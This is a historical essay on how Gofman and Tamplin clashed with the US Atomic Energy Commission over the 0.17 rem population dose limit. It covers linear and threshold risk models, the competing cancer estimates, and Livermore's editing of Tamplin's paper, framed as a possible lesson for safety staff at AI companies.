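# How disputes over acceptable risk split the nuclear establishment, and what they suggest for AI developers' safety staff

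## Dose limits, risk models and kinds of dissent

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear programme from 1947 until Congress divided its work between new agencies in the mid-1970s. It built the weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated the power plants. It also funded most of the research into what radiation does to people. *Containing the Atom* (J. Samuel Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's regulatory successor, puts its share at about 90 percent of national spending on the subject in 1969. At the end of the 1960s, some of the specialists the AEC paid clashed with it over how much radiation the rules should let the public receive. The dispute centred on an average of 0.17 rem a year. Several of the dissenters lost staff, left, and became public opponents of the industry they had worked for.

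Why did specialists who shared data and employers become enemies over a number? A similar question arises today at companies that build advanced AI, where safety specialists also argue with their employers about how much risk to accept.

Most people who did the AEC's work were employed by its contractors, which had about 125,000 staff in 1969, compared with about 7,200 at the AEC itself. The contractors ran the laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Livermore in California, so a biologist at Livermore was paid by the University of California with AEC money. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of eighteen members of Congress, oversaw the AEC and handled nearly all nuclear legislation. A radiation specialist with a complaint had few places in government to take it outside the AEC, its laboratories and the Joint Committee.

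### Dose and collective dose

Radiation damages tissue by depositing energy in it, which strips electrons from atoms and can cause mutations in cells. Dose, in its basic sense, is the energy absorbed per unit of mass, and its older unit is the rad. Some kinds of radiation do more harm than others for the same absorbed energy, so health physicists, who protect people from radiation, multiply rads by a weighting factor to get rem. Under the 1960 convention, one rad of neutrons counted as 10 rem and one rad of X-rays as 1 rem. One rem is 1,000 millirem, or 0.01 sievert in modern units. Natural sources such as cosmic rays and rocks gave the average person about 0.15 rem a year, according to estimates from the early 1960s.

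Collective dose, measured in person-rem, is the average dose in a group multiplied by the number of people in it. A million people who receive 0.1 rem each have a collective dose of 100,000 person-rem, and so do 10,000 people who receive 10 rem each. Whether those two situations are equally bad depends on how harm varies with dose.

### Three dose-response models

Three formulas have dominated the argument. In each, "risk" means the chance of harm beyond what a person already faces, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from data.

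- **Threshold:** risk = 0 up to some dose T, and *a* × (dose − T) above it.
- **Linear no-threshold (LNT):** risk = *a* × dose.
- **Linear-quadratic:** risk = *a* × dose + *b* × dose².

As an invented example with convenient figures, suppose that people who received 100 rem have an extra cancer death rate of 1 in 100. All three curves can be drawn through that point, but they predict different numbers of deaths among the million people who received 0.1 rem each. The linear model predicts ten, at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per rem. A linear-quadratic curve whose two terms contribute equally at 100 rem predicts five, because the squared term is negligible at low doses and only half the slope remains. A model with a threshold at 1 rem predicts none.

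Under the linear model, every rem carries the same risk, whoever receives it, so the expected number of deaths is *a* times the collective dose. Anyone who accepts the model can therefore calculate expected deaths from a tiny dose to a large population. In the example, each resident's added risk is 1 in 100,000, which most people would ignore, but the total is still ten expected deaths. Beyea (2012), in *The scientific jigsaw puzzle*, calls it one of the biggest paradoxes of the low-dose debate that a risk can be a minor concern for the individual and a major one for society. Under a threshold model, this multiplication is invalid because doses below the threshold cause no harm, however many people receive them.

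Counting cancer deaths would not settle the matter. If about 16 percent of those million people will die of cancer anyway, that is 160,000 deaths, and chance alone moves such a total by several hundred, so ten more could not be detected. A pathologist could not identify them either, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other and may take ten or twenty years to appear.

On the linear model, the number of extra cases grows with the dose and with the number of people studied, while the random noise grows with the square root of the number of people. Detecting the effect of a tenth of the dose therefore takes about a hundred times as many subjects. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, worked out an example for mice. He started from experiments in which 30 roentgens of X-rays (about 30 rem) doubled the natural mutation rate. If the response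 is linear, 0.15 rem should raise the rate by half a percent. Testing that directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 percent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 percent. Raising the dose to 5 rem, to imitate a woman's exposure over her childbearing years, would still require about 10 million mice, and researchers would then have to extrapolate from mice to people.

There were no human data near the doses in dispute. The best evidence in 1960 concerned leukaemia after a single sudden exposure, and the relationship between dose and risk was a straight line down to about 50 rads, some 300 times the yearly average of 0.17 rem. The public would receive its dose slowly, and in mice slow exposure produced only about a quarter as many mutations as the same dose delivered at once. Later work has narrowed the gap. Beyea reports that follow-up of more than 80,000 Japanese bomb survivors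 has led to near-universal agreement on an excess of cancer above 0.1 sievert (10 rem). The National Academies' *Summary and Research Needs* sets its boundary for "low dose" at about the same level, which is still nearly 60 times the yearly average.

At doses too low for effects to be observed directly, people have to infer the risk from cell biology and from the shape of the dose-response curve at higher doses, and they have reached different conclusions. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) reports that in 1958 a United Nations committee treated the threshold and no-threshold models as equally valid for leukaemia, and that a year later a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences objected that the experiments supported a curved relationship, and hence presumably a threshold. The Federal Radiation Council, which Congress had set up in 1959 to advise the president,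 declined to choose between the models, and its staff wrote that "forceful arguments can be made either way".

The Council adopted the possibility of harm at every dose as a cautious working assumption. It added that, by general agreement, the true effect would not exceed what a straight line predicted. Two scientists can use the same formula and the same value of *a* but interpret the result differently. If the formula gives ten deaths, a scientist who treats the line as an upper limit expects somewhere between none and ten, while a colleague who treats it as the best available estimate takes ten as a forecast that a responsible agency ought to act on.

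### Who set the limits, and how

Most of the recommended dose limits came from two expert bodies, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) and its American counterpart, the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP). Both dated from the late 1920s, when the main concern was X-rays and radium. They were small, had no legal power, and guarded their independence from governments, but governments mostly adopted their figures. The Federal Radiation Council, made up of cabinet secretaries and the chairman of the AEC, turned the advice into guidance for federal agencies. The AEC wrote the limits into binding rules for the plants it licensed.

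The ICRP and the NCRP were independent, but they drew on a small group of people. Karl Z. Morgan, for instance, sat on both while he directed health physics at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory.

By 1960 the bodies largely agreed on three dose limits, all of them on top of natural background and medical treatment:

| Who | Dose limit | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation workers | 5 rem a year on average | Low risk of detectable injury, and workable in practice |
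| An individual member of the public | 0.5 rem a year | A tenth of the worker's limit, and comparable with natural background |
| A large population, on average | 0.17 rem a year | 5 rem over 30 years, to limit genetic harm |

A worker's cumulative dose was limited to 5 rem for each year of age past 18, with no more than 3 rem in any thirteen weeks, so a worker of 30 could have accumulated 60 rem. The Federal Radiation Council's *Background Material for the Development of Radiation Protection Standards* (1960) lists several reasons for setting a lower limit for the public: the public includes children, who may be more sensitive; its exposure lasts a lifetime; and its members were not asked to consent, whereas workers at least in principle chose their jobs. None of these reasons explains why the public limit was a tenth of the workers', a factor that Walker says the ICRP and NCRP picked "rather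 arbitrarily".

The limit on the population average came from concern about mutation, the hazard that most troubled radiation scientists in the 1950s. Experiments on fruit flies since the 1920s had given them good reason to think that genetic damage had no threshold and that children inherited it. If mutations rise in proportion to dose, the burden on later generations depends on the total dose to future parents, however unevenly they share it. The advisory bodies therefore limited the average dose to 5 rem in the first 30 years of life, roughly the span before people have their children, which works out to about 0.17 rem a year.

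The Federal Radiation Council reached the same figure by a second method. Where inspectors knew only the average contamination of an area, the Council's staff assumed that most individuals would receive no more than three times the average, an assumption they called arbitrary. They therefore divided 0.5 rem by three, which gave 0.17 rem. They then noted that this figure would also keep the population within the genetic limit, a convenient coincidence that has left some confusion about what the number was for. Neither calculation estimated how many cancers 0.17 rem a year might cause across the whole country. Two AEC-funded scientists made such an estimate in 1969.

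The Council's staff acknowledged that, for all these figures, existing knowledge gave no firm basis for preferring one value to another within a factor of two or three. They disliked the phrase "maximum permissible dose" because it suggested otherwise, and proposed "Radiation Protection Guide" instead, which they defined as a dose that nobody should exceed without careful thought about the reasons.

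The dose limit came with a second duty, later named ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable" (the earlier wording was "as low as practicable"). An operator who meets the limit must keep reducing doses below it for as long as the reduction is worth the trouble. The rule makes sense only if low doses may do harm, since below a known threshold there would be nothing to gain. To a health physicist who took ALARA seriously, 0.17 rem was a backstop that a well-run industry would never approach. A critic could answer that the law still permitted 0.17 rem, and that "reasonably" allowed the operator's costs to count against further reductions.

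### What there is to disagree about

A quarrel over a dose limit can be about three different things, and the people in it often do not notice which.

They can disagree about the size of the risk, either over the value of *a* or over the shape of the curve. They can also disagree about exposure. In the example of the million residents, an engineer might accept the linear model but reject the estimate of ten deaths, believing that no plant will ever give its neighbours 0.1 rem. Or they can agree on both risk and exposure, expect ten deaths, and disagree about whether the electricity justifies them.

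Only exposure can be measured fairly directly, at least once the plants are running. Weinberg called the size of the risk at low doses "trans-scientific", a word he coined for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. He kept these apart from questions of value, which he thought belonged to politics. The distinction is sound, but the official definitions combined the two. In 1954 the NCRP explained a permissible dose as one at which the probability of injury was so low that the average individual would readily accept it. Estimating that probability calls for a biologist, but the committee was also making a claim about what other people would accept, and making it on their behalf. Six years later the Federal Radiation Council said outright that balancing risk against benefit was "a matter of informed judgment" that involved social, economic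 and political factors. Once a limit is in force, however, an agency can easily defend the judgment as though it were a measurement, and a dissenter can attack it in the same way.

In this report, a *threshold dispute* is a disagreement over how much risk is acceptable. The threshold is the line between tolerable and intolerable risk, not the threshold dose of the first model. Such a dispute can arise even when nobody has broken a rule. A report of wrongdoing, by contrast, alleges that a plant exceeded its limit or falsified its records, and an investigator can compare the conduct with the rule. The two can be closely related, as they were in uranium mining around 1960. The Council's staff thought it prudent to assume that significant numbers of miners were breathing more radioactivity than the advisory bodies recommended, which was a matter of comparing air samples with a published figure.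 If the staff had said the figure itself was too high, that would have been a threshold dispute, and air samples could not have settled it because the disagreement would have been about how much risk to accept.

This difference matters to dissenters because procedures that protect people who report violations apply only when there is a violation. A specialist who says the limit itself is wrong, while everyone complies with it, has none to report. If the employer responds by censoring a paper or cutting a budget, that can add a dispute about misconduct, which is usually more bitter than the original dispute about risk.

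The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual terms for what unhappy members of an organisation can do. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or use *voice*, which means trying to change the organisation without leaving it, by appealing to management, to a higher authority or to anyone who will listen. A dissent channel is a recognised route for voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and readier to speak. Hirschman saw that the possibility of leaving gives a complaint some force, but that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained best, tend to go first. He also worried that voice could fail when critics stayed, as with the officials who doubted the Vietnam War from inside the US government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance.

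## Why the same dose limit gave thousands of deaths or almost none

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at Livermore with AEC funding. Gofman, a chemist and physician, directed the laboratory's biomedical research, and Tamplin, a biophysicist, led a group under him. On 29 October 1969, at an engineers' symposium in San Francisco, they estimated that there would be about 16,000 extra cancer cases a year if every American received the permitted average of 0.17 rem a year. The following year, an AEC commissioner put the toll from the country's nuclear plants, including planned ones, at less than one.

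Both sides were multiplying a dose by a risk. They disagreed somewhat about the risk, but most of the gap came from the dose.

### The estimate and how it grew

Edward Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy and Its Impact* (2023), reconstructs the calculation. He is a determined critic of the linear no-threshold model, but the arithmetic is simple enough to check:

1. A person who receives 0.17 rem a year from birth accumulates about 5 rem by the age of 30.
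2. Each rem raises the yearly rate of cancer by 1 percent, so 5 rem raise it by 5 percent.
3. The natural rate was about 280 cases a year per 100,000 people, and 5 percent of 280 is 14.
4. Among roughly 100 million Americans over 30, that makes 14,000 extra cases a year.

Gofman and Tamplin then added 2,000 cases because young children are more sensitive to radiation, bringing the total to 16,000. Calabrese finds no numerical basis for this addition. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, also give 16,000 and call it the paper's "minimum estimate". Walker gives 17,000, which does not match this calculation.

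The boldest assumption was that each rem of radiation raises the rate of every form of cancer by about 1 percent. In the mid-1960s researchers had little usable human data except on leukaemia and thyroid cancer. An ICRP task group estimated in 1965 that one rad to each of a million people would eventually cause about 20 leukaemias, 10 to 30 thyroid cancers and 20 other cancers. In the printed version of their talk, Gofman and Tamplin (1970) argued that radiation induces every form of human cancer and proposed, as a general law, that a given dose raises the rate of each form by about the same percentage. Leukaemia is rare, while cancers of the lung, breast and bowel are common, so an equal percentage rise in all of them yields far more than the task group's one other cancer for each leukaemia. Gofman and Tamplin took the "doubling dose", the dose that would double the natural rate, to be 100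 rem, which works out at 1 percent per rem.

By April 1970 the total in circulation was 32,000. Calabrese gives two accounts of the change. In one, Gofman and Tamplin halved the doubling dose to 50 rem, which doubled their estimate. In the other, which he takes from their 1971 book *Poisoned Power*, they assumed that natural radiation causes about a tenth of the country's 320,000 annual cancer deaths. The permitted dose was about as large as the natural one, so it would cause about as many more. Calabrese suspects that they had the total in mind and adjusted the inputs to reach it. The match between the two results is less suspicious than he makes it sound, because both calculations use a 10 percent increase in cancer from the permitted dose. The accounts differ on whether the 32,000 are cases or deaths, and many later writers have confused cases with deaths.

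A 1971 paper by Gofman, Tamplin and two co-authors estimated between 9,428 and 104,259 deaths a year. The range was wide because the paper varied its assumptions about how soon after exposure the extra risk begins and how long it lasts, and there were very few data on either.

### The AEC's reply

The AEC's staff answered that the whole country could not receive such a dose. The limits applied at the boundary of a plant, and people further away would receive less. For the national average to reach 0.17 rem, almost everybody would have to live close to a reactor releasing as much as the rules allowed. Victor Bond, associate director of the AEC's Brookhaven laboratory, complained of a "fictitious dose" delivered to a "fictitious population". AEC commissioner James Ramey said in March 1970 that a plant's neighbour could expect a few millirem a year. Another commissioner, Theos Thompson, estimated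 that releases from all the plants operating, under construction and planned would statistically cause less than one extra case of cancer or leukaemia a year. He said this was a fifty-thousandth of what Gofman and Tamplin alleged.

Bond also estimated the annual toll if the whole population received the full 0.17 rem. According to Calabrese, he put it between zero and 3,400, with the most probable value far below the upper end. Gofman later quoted a figure of 3,200 as Bond's "conservative" estimate and left out that it was an upper bound. The omission was unfair to Bond, but he was one of the AEC's leading defenders, and even he could not rule out thousands of cancers a year if everyone received that dose.

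### One formula, two doses

Both death estimates come from multiplying the collective dose by the risk per person-rem. The population in 1970 was about 200 million, so an annual dose of 0.17 rem per person gives an annual collective dose of 34 million person-rem.

The risk per person-rem is harder to estimate. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee known as BEIR I (for "biological effects of ionizing radiation") published estimates that later summaries convert to between 115 and 621 deaths per million person-rem. For comparison, 16,000 cases from 34 million person-rem works out to 471 per million, 32,000 cases works out to 941, and Bond's upper bound is 100. The table applies all five coefficients to the full permitted dose and then to an average of 0.01 millirem, an illustrative figure chosen to show the effect of a very small dose.

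| Risk per million person-rem | Yearly toll if everyone receives 0.17 rem | Yearly toll if everyone receives 0.01 millirem (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Bond's upper bound) | 3,400 | 0.2 |
| 115 (BEIR I, low) | 3,900 | 0.2 |
| 471 (Gofman and Tamplin, 1969) | 16,000 | 0.9 |
| 621 (BEIR I, high) | 21,100 | 1.2 |
| 941 (Gofman and Tamplin, 1970) | 32,000 | 1.9 |

Moving from the lowest coefficient to the highest multiplies the toll by about nine, while moving from the larger dose to the smaller divides it by 17,000. Under the AEC's account of exposure, even Gofman and Tamplin's highest coefficient gives no more than about two cancers a year. Thompson's factor of 50,000 must also come mostly from the difference in dose, because even if he used Bond's coefficient, exposure would account for a factor of more than 5,000.

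The BEIR I range may be too high. *Origin of Risk Coefficients*, a short technical note, divides the committee's death totals by the collective dose and gets 87 to 458 deaths per million person-rem, about a quarter lower at each end. This lower range fits the committee's published figures better. The committee estimated 3,000 to 15,000 deaths a year at 0.17 rem, most likely 5,000 to 7,000, in *Somatic Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (National Academies Press), the chapter of its 1972 report on harm to exposed people themselves.

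Most of the spread in the committee's estimate comes from people irradiated as children. An *absolute* risk model assumes that a rem adds a fixed number of cancers per million people each year, whereas a *relative* model assumes that it raises the natural rate by a fixed percentage. For someone irradiated at the age of five, the relative model predicts far more cancers in old age, when the natural rate is much higher. At 0.1 rem a year, with the risk lasting for life, the relative model gave 5,869 annual deaths from cancers other than leukaemia among people irradiated before the age of ten, and the absolute model gave 122. The youngest survivors of the atomic bombs were still under 36 in 1970, so nobody could yet tell which model was right.

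The committee also thought that counting non-fatal cancers would roughly double its figures. If the October 1969 figure of 16,000 counted cases rather than deaths, it corresponds to about 8,000 deaths, which is within the committee's range and not far above its most likely values. That first estimate was therefore fairly close, whatever the faults in its derivation, but the committee judged the later, larger totals to be overestimates.

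### Objections to the risk coefficient

Gofman admitted in San Francisco that the hard human data were for total doses of about 100 rads, and said he had drawn a straight line down from there to be conservative. His critics objected that the line might not hold. BEIR I still drew a straight line, although nearly all its evidence came from doses above 50 rem, delivered faster than 1 rem a minute. It called the linear hypothesis "the only workable approach" to estimating the risk numerically. Robert Finch, who chaired the Federal Radiation Council, had conceded in a letter attached to the council's *Radiation Protection Policy* (1970) that Gofman and Tamplin's approach was "similar in principle" to that of the expert bodies. But the experts thought the line probably overstated the risk, while Gofman and Tamplin called their result a minimum.

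The AEC had a stronger argument about the speed of exposure. Natural background radiation delivers its dose between a hundred million and a billion times more slowly than the bombs or the X-ray machines did. According to the National Academies Press chapter, radiation ionizes something in a given cell nucleus much less than once a day at background levels, compared with about 2,600 times a second at the high rates. A cell with days between hits has time to repair itself. The committee therefore expected its own figures to be too high for X-rays and gamma rays, and it could not rule out a true risk of zero. It also recognized that the figures might be too low, because high doses kill some of the cells that would otherwise have become cancerous.

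No one had a human correction factor for slow exposure. If cancer behaved like mutation in mice, where slow exposure did about a quarter as much damage as fast exposure, the committee's 5,000 to 7,000 deaths would fall to between 1,250 and 1,750. Even that would be over a thousand times Thompson's figure.

Calabrese has a different criticism, that Gofman and Tamplin misunderstood what a doubling dose is. Geneticists had used the term for a dose that, repeated in every generation, would eventually double the burden of inherited defects. In a National Academy panel's 1956 example, two million affected children would become four million, but only about a tenth of the increase would appear in the first generation. Calabrese argues that it is therefore wrong to treat 100 rem as the dose that doubles cancer in the people who receive it.

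He is right about the genetics, but the charge does little to weaken their argument. Gofman and Tamplin defined their doubling dose by cancer incidence, not inheritance, and BEIR I calculated its doubling doses for cancer the same way. The serious problem was their claim that all cancers have roughly the same doubling dose. Among the bomb survivors, the committee found doubling doses of 26 rads for leukaemia, 28 for breast cancer, 215 for lung cancer and 813 for cancers of the digestive tract other than the stomach. For people who were ten or older when the bombs fell, cancers other than leukaemia rose by only about 0.2 percent per rem, a fifth of the 1 percent that Gofman and Tamplin assumed in October 1969. For younger children the rise was about 2 percent per rem, compared with the 8 to 10 percent they assumed in their 1971 paper.

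BEIR I also traced part of the overestimate to an error in the estimated dose to the stomach. Some of the best data came from British patients treated with X-rays for ankylosing spondylitis, a spinal disease. To compare these patients' stomach cancers with their leukaemias, Gofman and Tamplin used a published estimate that implied a stomach dose of about 62 rads. The committee concluded that the dose was at least 250 rads, and quite possibly double that. If at least four times as much radiation had produced the same number of cancers, each rad was correspondingly less dangerous. With the corrected dose, the rise in cancer per rad for people in their twenties was between a fifth and a tenth of what Gofman and Tamplin by then assumed.

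Marvin Schneiderman, a biostatistician at the National Cancer Institute, likewise thought their estimates were ten times too high even on their own assumptions. A tenfold error would matter a great deal to anyone choosing a limit, but it could not explain the difference between tens of thousands of cancers and less than one.

### What a limit permits

Gofman and Tamplin had conceded in the October paper that the population had not received "anywhere near" 0.17 rads a year from atomic energy. They were challenging the rule, and argued that because the industry was about to grow and the government had declared a certain dose acceptable, the public was entitled to know what that dose would do. They asked for a limit at least ten times lower. If plants really needed only a tiny fraction of the allowance, such a cut would cost the industry little.

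The AEC could fairly reply that its boundary rule already kept power plants from reaching the national figure. But that figure, 0.17 rem, covered every source except medicine and natural background, and the government had not divided it up. Finch wrote in his letter that the government still had to consider whether reactors, other peaceful uses of nuclear energy and consumer products should each have a share. The boundary rule protected a person at the plant fence but did not cap the number of plants or how many people lived around them.

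A limit on collective dose meets both complaints, because it counts the people actually there and makes the permitted harm easy to calculate. In 1971 the AEC's regulatory staff proposed a design goal based on collective dose. Walker reports that the first draft allowed 100 person-rem a year within fifty miles for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity, and that the AEC then raised this to 400. Garrison and colleagues report that the AEC hoped to see 1,000 to 2,000 reactors. If 1,000 plants of 1,000 megawatts each had run exactly at the 400 person-rem goal, the collective dose would have been 400,000 person-rem a year. The BEIR I coefficients of 115 to 621 deaths per million person-rem would then give between 46 and 248 deaths a year. Gofman and Tamplin's figure was far too high as a forecast for nuclear power, but Thompson's "less than one" depended on plants continuing to release much less than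 even this stricter goal would have allowed.

### Where measurement ran out

Inspectors could check the dose half of the calculation by measuring what came out of the plants, but the risk half was much harder to check. Gofman himself had told a conference in 1964 that an adequate survey of low-level effects would have to follow between one and twenty million people for at least ten years. BEIR I described low-dose estimates of induced deaths as "beyond empirical demonstration" and called it unlikely that anyone could prove or disprove a true threshold for cancer in human populations.

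In 1972 Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific, and he thought a scientist's first duty was to say where the science ended. Neither side did this consistently. Gofman and Tamplin told a Senate subcommittee in November 1969 that they were presenting "hard evidence", though they were only extrapolating from old studies. The AEC's staff answered that the two had not proved their case for lower limits, but no estimate of low-dose risk, including the AEC's own, could have met that standard of proof.

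BEIR I came closer to what Weinberg wanted because it let the authorities choose their aim. It said that if they intended to minimise loss of life from radiation, they must be guided by the linear estimates and not rely on notions of a threshold.

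## How the Livermore dispute became a public break

Gofman and Tamplin's quarrel with the AEC began in the summer of 1969 over a paper on fallout from bomb tests, though the agency had good reason to like the paper. When they presented their cancer estimate that October, they still said they supported nuclear power. Within nine months, Tamplin had lost nearly all his staff and Gofman was accusing the AEC of lying to the public.

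### Sternglass's claim and Tamplin's review

In October 1968 Ernest Sternglass, a radiation physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, announced that fallout had killed 375,000 American infants between 1951 and 1966. Infant mortality had fallen steadily from 1935 to 1950 and more slowly afterwards. Sternglass assumed that the earlier trend would have continued without bomb tests, and he attributed every death above that trend to fallout. *Esquire* published the argument in 1969 as "The Death of All Children" and rushed copies to members of Congress, who were debating a missile defence system that Sternglass opposed.

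Few specialists believed Sternglass. Walker quotes an AEC official who remarked that young men's hair had been getting longer at about the same rate as the use of communications satellites had grown. Patricia Lindop and Joseph Rotblat, two British scientists who usually disagreed with the AEC, extended the trend backwards and found it implied that every American infant would have died less than a century earlier. The question still seemed worth asking because Alice Stewart of Oxford had reported in the 1950s that X-rays during pregnancy roughly doubled a child's risk of dying of cancer, though she too thought Sternglass had extrapolated too far.

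The AEC at first made no public comment and looked for a scientific answer. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995), Gofman recalls that headquarters sent Sternglass's paper to its laboratories and that he passed it to Tamplin. At a Livermore seminar in April 1969, Tamplin argued that living standards and antibiotics affected infant mortality far more than fallout did, and that Sternglass had exaggerated the effect of fallout at least a hundredfold. Tamplin's own upper limits for deaths from fallout were still 4,000 infants and 8,000 fetuses.

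John Totter, a biochemist, ran the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, which paid for the Livermore programme. In August he told Gofman and Tamplin by telephone that he liked the critique and was happy to see it in *Environment*, a magazine for general readers. But he wanted Tamplin to remove his own estimates and submit them to a technical journal such as *Health Physics*, where referees would check them. Gofman says he accused Totter of asking for a whitewash and told him to go to hell.

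Totter had scientific grounds for his request. He thought experiments on mice and dogs ruled out so many deaths, and new, disputed numbers usually go to referees. However, he wanted this check only for the half of the paper that embarrassed the AEC. Tamplin could have sent his derivation to referees and still given the range in the magazine, marked as provisional, but Walker records no such offer from either side. Totter wrote to Tamplin that the figures were not upper limits: "They are simply incorrect." The AEC did not try to stop publication, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the article in December.

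Both men already had suspicions before that telephone call. Gofman recalled that in 1963, three months after he started at Livermore, Totter's predecessor Charles Dunham summoned him and five others to Washington. Dunham wanted them to talk a colleague, Harold Knapp, out of publishing a calculation that people in Utah had received perhaps a hundred times as much radioactive iodine as the AEC had said was possible. The six checked Knapp's work and told him to publish it. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Oral History of Biochemist John Randolph Totter, Ph.D* (1995), Totter said that Dunham had never wanted Gofman, whom he thought "a little bit wild", and had accepted him only because Livermore's director insisted.

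Gofman had dissented bluntly inside the laboratory before this and suffered little for it. In about 1965 he told a meeting of Livermore's directors that a plan to dig a new Panama canal with hydrogen bombs was "biological insanity". He heard rumours afterwards that he was "the enemy within", but he kept his budget and his post.

### From Vermont to the Senate

That autumn Tamplin voiced his doubts outside the laboratory. Dean Abrahamson, a professor at the University of Minnesota, was campaigning to hold the planned Monticello nuclear plant to stricter state limits. He arranged for Tamplin to speak at public meetings in Vermont in September and Minnesota in October. The Minnesota organiser had warned Tamplin that doubts from a reputable scientist might "drive nuclear power plants from the state forever". Tamplin still went, and said designers should aim for almost complete containment of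 radioactivity.

Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* draws here on Ioanna Semendeferi's study of the Monticello dissenters. In her reading, the AEC was already branding Gofman and Tamplin as critics of nuclear power at the Vermont meeting, and the two men's support greatly strengthened the campaign against Monticello. If she is right, they acquired the label before they had published any estimate of cancers from the permitted dose, and while they still said they favoured nuclear power. The break then looks less like a clash of temperaments, because they had found allies whom the AEC regarded as opponents.

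The same dates count against Gofman and Tamplin's later claim that in October 1969 they had given the nuclear industry no special thought and expected it to welcome their findings. As Calabrese points out, they had been discussing the emission limits with Abrahamson since March. They can hardly have been surprised by the opposition, though that does not mean they doubted their own numbers.

On 18 November 1969 Gofman and Tamplin testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Gofman had been invited to discuss his work as an associate director of Livermore, but he instead presented the cancer estimate and urged the AEC to join him in seeking a lower radiation limit for the population. The testimony made national news, while the San Francisco talk had received one modest newspaper article.

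During the same visit, Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked them why they had not taken their views to other experts first. Gofman answered that the AEC would not take them seriously. Twenty-five years later, Gofman remembered Holifield saying of earlier critics, "We got them, and we'll get you." Walker quotes a witness who said that Holifield "gave Gofman a hard time", which is consistent with a threat but does not confirm one.

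Holifield's question was fair, but the internal routes were poor. Totter had already rejected Tamplin's figures, and he also controlled the programme's money. Gofman therefore went over Totter's head to Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, who had supervised his doctorate. "Hell, Glenn, I know we need electric power," he wrote, and complained that the staff were misleading Seaborg. By Gofman's account, Seaborg replied that the commissioners did not intervene in the departments and that Gofman would have to settle the matter with Totter. Seaborg could have asked someone outside Totter's division to judge the estimates. Robert Finch of the Federal Radiation Council arranged an outside review two months later, but by then Livermore had edited one of Tamplin's papers.

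### The edited paper

The AEC had also complained that it had no warning of the October talk. Livermore's director, Michael May, asked Gofman to submit future papers in advance. Gofman says that he asked whether anyone would censor them before he agreed, and that May replied, "Who would stand for that?" The first paper under this arrangement was Tamplin's, for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 28 December.

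The commissioners had considered restricting the two men. One proposal would have made laboratory employees either keep to scientific journals or clear their public statements with the AEC. Seaborg argued strongly against this, and the commissioners decided it was better for other scientists to criticise the pair than for the agency to restrict them. Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, nevertheless pressed Tamplin to rewrite his paper. Walker cannot say whether Batzel ignored the decision or had not heard of it. Batzel feared that people would take the paper for the official view of the laboratory or the AEC, and he particularly disliked a section on reactor safety that called for a halt to new plants. According to Gofman, Batzel said that Tamplin could present the original only as a private citizen, at his own expense and without help from the laboratory's secretaries.

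In December the laboratory tried to change the text, which turned an agreement to give notice into an argument about censorship. Gofman told the meeting's organiser that Livermore was a "scientific whorehouse" and that Tamplin would not be coming. Calabrese reports that the managers then gave way and paid for the trip. A disclaimer would have dealt with Batzel's worry about official views. The following spring May wrote to Seaborg that the two men did not speak for Livermore, and he later released the letter.

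Gofman and Tamplin later claimed that Batzel had left little but "the prepositions and conjunctions". At the time, Tamplin told the trade publication *Nucleonics Week* only that managers had asked him "to cool it or say things in a different way". Walker thinks the later claim is exaggerated, because Tamplin delivered a forceful version of his usual case at the Boston meeting, but Walker still calls Batzel's censorship indefensible. The AEC handed out a rebuttal there. This was ordinary scientific argument of the kind the commissioners had said they preferred, but coming straight after the editing, it seems to have enraged both men. Gofman says he and May did not speak for about nine months.

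### Insults and an ultimatum

In January 1970 the Joint Committee called Gofman to a hearing. He expected the AEC to bring in a series of experts to discredit him, so he and Tamplin wrote fourteen papers in about three weeks. Colleagues who used to fill his office stopped coming. Gofman recalled that two of them came to his door in the evening to say they agreed with his calculations but would not help. One explained that, unlike Gofman, they had no professorship to return to.

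The haste hurt the papers. Charles Mays, a physicist at the University of Utah, counted 71 numerical mistakes in a ten-page paper on bone cancer in dogs, which relied on his own group's data. He also accused them of leaving out results that did not fit a straight line. Calabrese says that Gofman answered some of the minor corrections but not that accusation. Mays had sharply criticized the AEC's statements on fallout and might have made a useful ally, but Gofman wrote to him, "I am really inclined to tell you how idiotic you truly must be".

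Gofman also attacked the AEC's staff as a group. "There is not a shred of honesty in any one of them," he told a luncheon in New York on 5 March 1970. Some of those officials had just argued internally for much tighter limits and lost, so he was denouncing people who partly agreed with him. He had no way of knowing this, because the AEC had not made their proposal public.

When the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, printed a critique by Victor Bond of Brookhaven, Gofman accused the association, the AEC and Bond of relying on "a stupid set of lies". May told him to stop sending "such libelous letters" or leave the laboratory. The ultimatum was about Gofman's tone, and he could still argue about cancer.

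At about the same time, the AEC's staff drafted a paper on taking "definitive action" against the two men. Removing them would end their standing as AEC scientists, but the press and Congress would object, and the agency would lose credibility with scientists. Seaborg had already told May that it would be "very counterproductive to fire them" and that the only real solution was to answer them in open debate. AEC officials also feared losing scientists they needed if they appeared to punish opinions.

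### The staff cuts

On 5 July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. His group had previously had a budget of more than $300,000 a year. "I guess you can't be a group leader if you don't have a group," he told the paper. Gofman had lost two of his twelve, but he did not consider this a reprisal because other offices had lost as many or more.

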